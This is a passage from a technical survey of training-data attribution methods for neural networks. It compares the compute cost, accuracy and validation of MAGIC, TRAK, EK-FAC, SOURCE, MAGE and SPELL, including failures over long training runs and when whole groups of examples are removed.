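| TRAK, 10 models, BERT on question answering | 73 | 15–24 |
| TRAK, 100 models, ImageNet | 167 | 33–56 |
| Datamodels, 5,000 models, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 1,000–1,700 |
| Datamodels, 300,000 models, CIFAR-10 | 300,000 | 60,000–100,000 |

These figures favor MAGIC because the datamodel trainings used only half the data. A full training run takes more compute than the unit in the table, so the true break-even points could be about half as high. Even then, datamodels only make sense for thousands of queries. The same pool of models can serve every query, and Ilyas and colleagues used theirs to fit a datamodel for each of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images.

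SOURCE needs about as much compute as running EK-FAC once for each checkpoint, and the usual set-up has six checkpoints. A version that averages the parameters within each segment needs three times as much compute as EK-FAC.

With many queries, storage also matters. One uncompressed gradient of the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 takes 0.5 GB, so keeping one for each of the 4,608 Wikitext training passages would take 2.3 TB. Shrinking each gradient to 4,000 numbers, as TRAK does for BERT, would reduce the total to about 74 MB. Bae and colleagues note that this gives TRAK an advantage over EK-FAC, which has to recompute the training gradients for new queries unless it stores them.

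### Sharing backward passes between queries

The compute MAGIC needs per query is less of a problem when the query is a total or an average. The average loss on 1,000 test examples, for instance, takes only one backward pass. The pass starts from the query's gradient and every later step is linear in it, so starting from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients gives the same weighted sum of their scores.

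Quirke and colleagues used this to find which training tokens gave a 7-billion-parameter model its knowledge of biosecurity. They combined a set of test questions into one query and attributed it to 130 million tokens of fine-tuning data. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that scored as most helpful raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

Getting separate scores for each query from shared passes is harder. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues introduced two methods for this, MAGE and SPELL.

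1. Choose a weighted combination of the queries and run one backward pass. The result, u, is a combined list of scores.
2. Run one forward pass that computes how the final parameters would move if the data weights shifted in the direction u. The dot product of this movement with a query's ordinary gradient is also the dot product of u with that query's unknown scores.
3. Estimate each query's scores as the closest possible mixture of the combined lists found so far.
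4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

MAGE chooses the combinations to minimise the total squared error over all the scores, which favours queries with large scores. SPELL chooses them to maximise the average LDS, in which every query counts equally.

Suppose two training examples have true scores of (3, 0) for query A and (0.6, 0.8) for query B, and we can run only one pass. Measuring A alone gets A exactly right and estimates B as (0.6, 0). The total squared error is 0.64, but the cosine similarity between B's estimated and true scores is 0.6. Measuring A/3 + B instead gives both queries a similarity of 0.89 but raises the total squared error to 2. Chen and colleagues show that this similarity approximates the LDS a query would get if exact scores predicted the model's outputs perfectly.

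Score lists for real queries vary far more in size than these do. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 1,000 queries, their sizes spanned more than eight orders of magnitude, and the largest quarter of the queries made up 99.2% of the total squared size. MAGE can therefore have a tiny total error while getting most queries wrong.

The table gives results for 500 queries on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and a small language model fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The LDS is measured with 1% of the training data removed. The error is relative to the size of the full table of scores, and 0 is perfect.

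| Backward passes | Method | CIFAR-10 LDS | TinyStories LDS | CIFAR-10 error | TinyStories error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 50 | MAGE | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 100 | SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 100 | MAGE | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

Both methods are much less accurate than exact MAGIC, which scored 0.91 and above 0.99 with all 500 passes. SPELL with 50 passes takes the compute of at least 150 to 250 training runs, plus the forward passes, which is comparable to a large TRAK ensemble. Its LDS of 0.34 is not far above the 0.25 that earlier methods reached on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues did not run TRAK or EK-FAC on the same models, so it isn't clear which method would be more accurate with that much compute.

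MAGE can be the better choice even for predicting retraining, if the queries of interest have large scores. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries and 500 passes, its LDS was 0.92 on the quarter of queries with the largest scores and 0.35 on the quarter with the smallest, compared with 0.76 and 0.59 for SPELL. Users can check which group a query belongs to before running any passes, because ranking queries by the size of their ordinary gradient on the finished model gives almost the same order as ranking them by score size.

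### Which method for which job

- **Explaining a few outputs, or one average over many:** MAGIC, provided that the training run is available to repeat with a smooth recipe. Quirke and colleagues recommend it especially for filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, where mistakes are costly.
- **Explaining hundreds of outputs separately:** SPELL if the aim is to predict retraining for all of them, and MAGE if the largest effects matter most. If only some of the outputs really matter, exact MAGIC on those is a better use of the same passes.
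- **Searching for influential examples across thousands of queries:** TRAK, or TrackStar when the training set is very large. Both can reuse stored gradients, and the results are good enough to produce a shortlist for testing by retraining.
- **Studying a model that someone else trained:** EK-FAC or TrackStar, which need only the final model and the training data. MAGIC and SOURCE also need checkpoints from during training, which most developers of open-weight models don't release.
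- **Working from saved checkpoints when MAGIC is too expensive:** SOURCE, particularly if training stopped early or had several stages.
- **Studying how a training algorithm behaves on average:** datamodels, if the model is small enough to train thousands of times, and otherwise TRAK.

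## Checking whether the scores can be trusted

Scores can predict poorly even when the gradient is correct, and poor scores can still look plausible. Lee and colleagues scored blocks of training text for their effect on an arithmetic query, using both MAGIC and a method that takes much less compute, the dot product of each block's gradient with the query's gradient at a single checkpoint. The simpler method ranked arithmetic text among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, as expected. But its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC on the same retrained models. Checking the scores therefore requires retraining, not just reading the top-ranked examples.

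### Retraining with the same seed

The basic check is the fixed-run version of the LDS, and Quirke and colleagues' Bergson library has a command for it.

The main decision is how many models to retrain. Lee and colleagues used 12 for a full training run and 48 for shorter stretches, Chen and colleagues used 300, and Quirke and colleagues used 400. The table shows roughly how precisely the correlation for one query can be estimated with each number of models, using the standard 95% interval.

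| Retrained models | True LDS if the measured value is 0.2 | True LDS if the measured value is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.42 to 0.69 | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| 48 | −0.09 to 0.46 | 0.91 to 0.97 |
| 300 | 0.09 to 0.31 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| 400 | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.94 to 0.96 |

Twelve retrained models are enough to distinguish near-perfect scores from poor ones, but with so few, a measured 0.2 could come from useless scores or from fairly good ones. Forty-eight are enough to confirm that a set-up works. Retraining that many takes 10 to 16 times as much compute as one MAGIC query, although the same models can be reused for every query.

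A low LDS can also come from a problem with the check. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the model's loss was almost zero, and removing 1% of the data typically changed it by only 6 × 10⁻⁶. Their 32-bit arithmetic was accurate to about 10⁻⁶. If the changes had been much smaller, rounding would have scrambled their ranking, lowering the LDS however good the scores were. An LDS near −1 usually means that the code is missing a minus sign, since a positive score predicts that removal will lower the loss.

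### Removing too much data

Chen and colleagues measured the LDS of exact MAGIC with 1% and 5% of the training data removed. On CIFAR-10, averaged over ten seeds, it fell from 0.909 at 1% to 0.778 at 5%. For a language model fine-tuned on TinyStories, averaged over four runs, it was 0.995 at 1% and 0.996 at 5%.

The fall on CIFAR-10 is what curvature would produce, because adding up individual effects leaves out interactions between the removed images. Removing 5% of the images (2,500) instead of 1% (500) increases the number of effects in the sum fivefold, but it increases the number of missing pairwise interactions about 25-fold, from 125,000 to 3.1 million. Many interactions cancel out in a random subset, but the error still grows faster than the effects do.

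The TinyStories model probably avoided this problem because fine-tuning barely changed its parameters. It trained for 256 steps from a pretrained state, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, whereas the image classifier trained for 2,000 steps from scratch. When the parameters change so little, the loss can respond almost linearly to the data weights. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, so they don't show which difference mattered.

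Curvature also limits the claim to be "near-optimal" in the MAGIC paper's title. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that their method is in some sense optimal among linear predictors, because its predictions are almost perfect when the training set is close to complete. The claim doesn't cover nonlinear predictors, and it doesn't guarantee that MAGIC has the best additive scores for removing 20% of the data. MAGIC's predictions follow the tangent to the curve at the full training set, and a line fitted to the results of 20% removals could be closer to the curve for removals of that size.

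The remedy is to measure the LDS at the fraction of examples that will be removed. For one known set of examples and one model, it's better to retrain without that set than to compute scores, because retraining gives an exact answer and takes one training run instead of three to five. MAGIC is worth the extra compute when there are many candidate sets, or when the aim is to find which examples matter.

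### Long runs from scratch

Most successful tests of MAGIC on language models have used fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues instead trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The models were trained on problems that required multiplying and then adding, and tested on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying. MAGIC scored each block of 512 training tokens.

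For a model with 86 million parameters, attribution over the full run failed. The running gradient Δ_t grew by 0.4–0.5% with every step of the backward pass. That sounds harmless, but it compounds. The largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a gradient that starts at 1 and grows by 0.45% per step reaches it after

ln(3.4 × 10³⁸) / ln(1.0045) ≈ 88.7 / 0.00449 ≈ 19,800 steps

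The run had 30,518 steps, so the gradient overflowed long before the backward pass reached the start of training. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

The same growth would take more than 150,000 steps to overflow 64-bit numbers, but the scores would still be useless. The largest finite score was 5.5 × 10³⁰, and removing one block of text cannot change a loss by anywhere near that much. A slope that steep can only hold for a tiny change in the block's weight.

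Lee and colleagues then clipped the running gradient, which limits its size during the backward pass and leaves the training run unchanged. Every score was finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. Each LDS was based on 12 retrained models, too few to distinguish these results from chance, though both are clearly far below MAGIC's usual accuracy. Clipping also alters the gradient, so the low LDS could be due to clipping, to the failure of a linear prediction over such a long run, or to both. Raising ε_root to 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻² didn't help either, because the model no longer learned arithmetic.

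Short windows worked much better. For each window, Lee and colleagues loaded a saved checkpoint, trained for a few more steps on new text, and attributed only those steps. In a model with 152 million parameters, they tested four windows of 100 steps, each with 48 retrained models and eight queries.

| Test problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS |
|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
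| 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

The smaller model's results varied far more with the settings.

| Blocks per step | Steps in the window | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.85 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 256 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 400 | −0.08 |

At 256 blocks per step, longer windows were clearly worse. The effect of batch size is harder to judge because, with a fixed amount of text, smaller batches also mean more steps. A window with 64 blocks per step had an LDS of only 0.08, but Lee and colleagues did not run the smaller model for 100 steps with 512 blocks each, which would have helped to separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of steps.

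These results don't set a maximum length for other training runs. Chen and colleagues' image classifier trained from scratch for 2,000 steps and still had an LDS of 0.909, so the smoothness of the recipe matters as well as the number of steps.

The learning rate is another likely factor. Deng and colleagues studied a related method that also makes a first-order prediction through each AdamW step. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the method's predictions had a rank correlation with retraining results of 0.79 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 0.09 at 10⁻³. At every learning rate, predictions were almost perfect for examples used just before the end of training and worse for earlier ones. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the size of each example's error without retraining, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors. Nobody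 has extended this analysis to MAGIC.

Anyone attributing a long run should record the size of Δ_t during the backward pass. If it keeps growing, or if individual scores are larger than the loss, the full-run scores are not usable and a short window is better. Checking a window also takes less compute. The 48 retrainings for one 100-step window processed about 1.3 billion tokens in total, less than half the 3 billion in the larger model's original run.

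### Applying the scores to another run

Scores that pass the same-seed check can still carry over poorly to other runs. Lee and colleagues compared four windows that trained on identical blocks but differed in batch size, optimiser or ε_root. The rank correlations between their block scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Between runs with different seeds, the correlations were 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

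Deleting the blocks that one run's scores mark as harmful therefore can't be relied on to improve a new run. *f-INE* (2025) also found large differences in influence scores between seeds and between data orders. It proposes measuring an example's influence by how easily one can tell apart the distributions of results from training with and without that example.

Patterns by type of data were much more consistent across seeds and settings than the rankings of individual blocks. The arithmetic text came in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and code. Worked examples and isolated facts were consistently over-represented among the highest and lowest scores, and web text was under-represented while the model was still learning the skill. A claim about a type of data can therefore hold for the training recipe even when the block rankings do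 not.

One test that takes little compute is to calculate the scores for a second seed and correlate the two lists. This adds the equivalent of three to five training runs per query but requires no retraining on subsets. If the lists disagree, decisions about future runs should be based on scores averaged over seeds.

Checking such an average by retraining takes a lot of compute. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test of just 50 training examples on a set of 1,024 text sequences. For each of 50 seeds, the test required training one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out one example, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

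### Removing a chosen group

The LDS uses random removals, but people usually want to remove specific examples. Gunn argues that additive scores can be accurate for random subsets but badly wrong for worst-case ones. Examples in a random subset are mostly unrelated, so their interactions tend to be small and cancel out, whereas the interactions among closely related examples can all have the same sign and add up.

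Gunn also objects that the error becomes unreasonable once enough examples are removed, and that more computing power cannot reduce it. MAGIC's gradient is already exact, so the remaining error comes from the linear approximation. He nevertheless calls MAGIC the strongest result among methods that assume additivity. Under that assumption, he thinks its main drawback is that the user must choose the query before the heavy computation begins. A new query only requires another backward pass and does not make the scores less accurate.

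Lee and colleagues ran a severe test of group removal. Starting from the checkpoint at which the larger model could solve 17 problems, they deleted one type of arithmetic text at a time and trained on the rest for eight epochs. Each deletion removed 12.5% of the blocks. The table gives the number of test problems solved, averaged over three seeds. It also shows how common each type was among the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks in the matching 100-step window, relative to its share of the data.

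| Deleted text | Frequency among most helpful | Frequency among most harmful | Problems solved, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64× | 2.43× | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 2.14× | 2.16× | 126 |
| Code | 1.39× | 1.41× | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 1.21× | 1.23× | 144 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Without worked examples, the model lost the skill entirely, but nobody could have predicted this from the average scores. The average score of each type was small and changed sign from window to window, because strongly helpful and strongly harmful blocks nearly cancelled out.

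Ranking the types by how common they were among the extreme scores gave the same order as ranking them by how much damage their deletion did. With only four types, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24. The deletions were also more drastic than anything MAGIC is meant to predict, since they lasted for eight epochs and the scores covered 100 steps. Worked examples were the only type written in the format of the test, so part of the collapse may have come from the model losing the format rather than the arithmetic.

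Quirke and colleagues' test on biosecurity knowledge is more encouraging. They removed a large, deliberately chosen set of data, the 10% of fine-tuning tokens that MAGIC ranked as most helpful, and the loss rose about 21 times as much as when they removed a random 10%. This supports using the scores to select data. But they did not compare the increase with the amount MAGIC predicted, so the test does not show whether the scores can predict the size of the effect. They also fine-tuned with LoRA at a low learning rate, which probably kept the model close to its starting point.

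After the scores have been used to select a group of training examples, retraining once without that group shows how removing it affects that model. When there are too many groups to retrain for each, it makes sense to build the validation subsets from similar groups, such as all the text from one source, instead of drawing them at random.

Gunn's own method tries to remove the linear limit by including higher-order terms, which capture interactions between training examples. It avoids storing these terms directly, which would be impractical because 50,000 training examples have 1.25 billion pairs.

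1. Choose a random direction in the space of data weights.
2. Run training once with the weights shifted by an unknown amount z in that direction, and carry every quantity as a polynomial in z. The coefficients of the final parameters give their first, second and higher derivatives along that direction.
3. Repeat for k random directions and store the results.
4. To predict a removal, apply the query to the stored polynomials and combine the answers according to how strongly each direction overlaps with the removed examples.

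The user can choose the query at step 4, after all training is finished. Gunn proves that the error shrinks as k grows, provided that the higher-order terms get smaller fast enough, but halving the error takes about four times as many directions. With the constants in the proof, an error parameter of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure would require about 60,000 directions, though far fewer may be enough in practice.

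So far, Gunn has tested the method only on microgpt, a tiny language model that learns to generate names. He trained it for 1,000 steps, using one name per step, and predicted what its loss on the name "max" would be if the 18 names containing an "x" were removed from the training data. With 500 directions, predictions that included second- and third-order terms were more accurate than the linear one. The removed names were fewer than 2% of those used in training, so a linear prediction can be inadequate even for a small group when its members are closely related. Gunn calls these experiments "extremely minimal", and he did not measure how quickly the higher-order terms shrink in larger models or with more training data.
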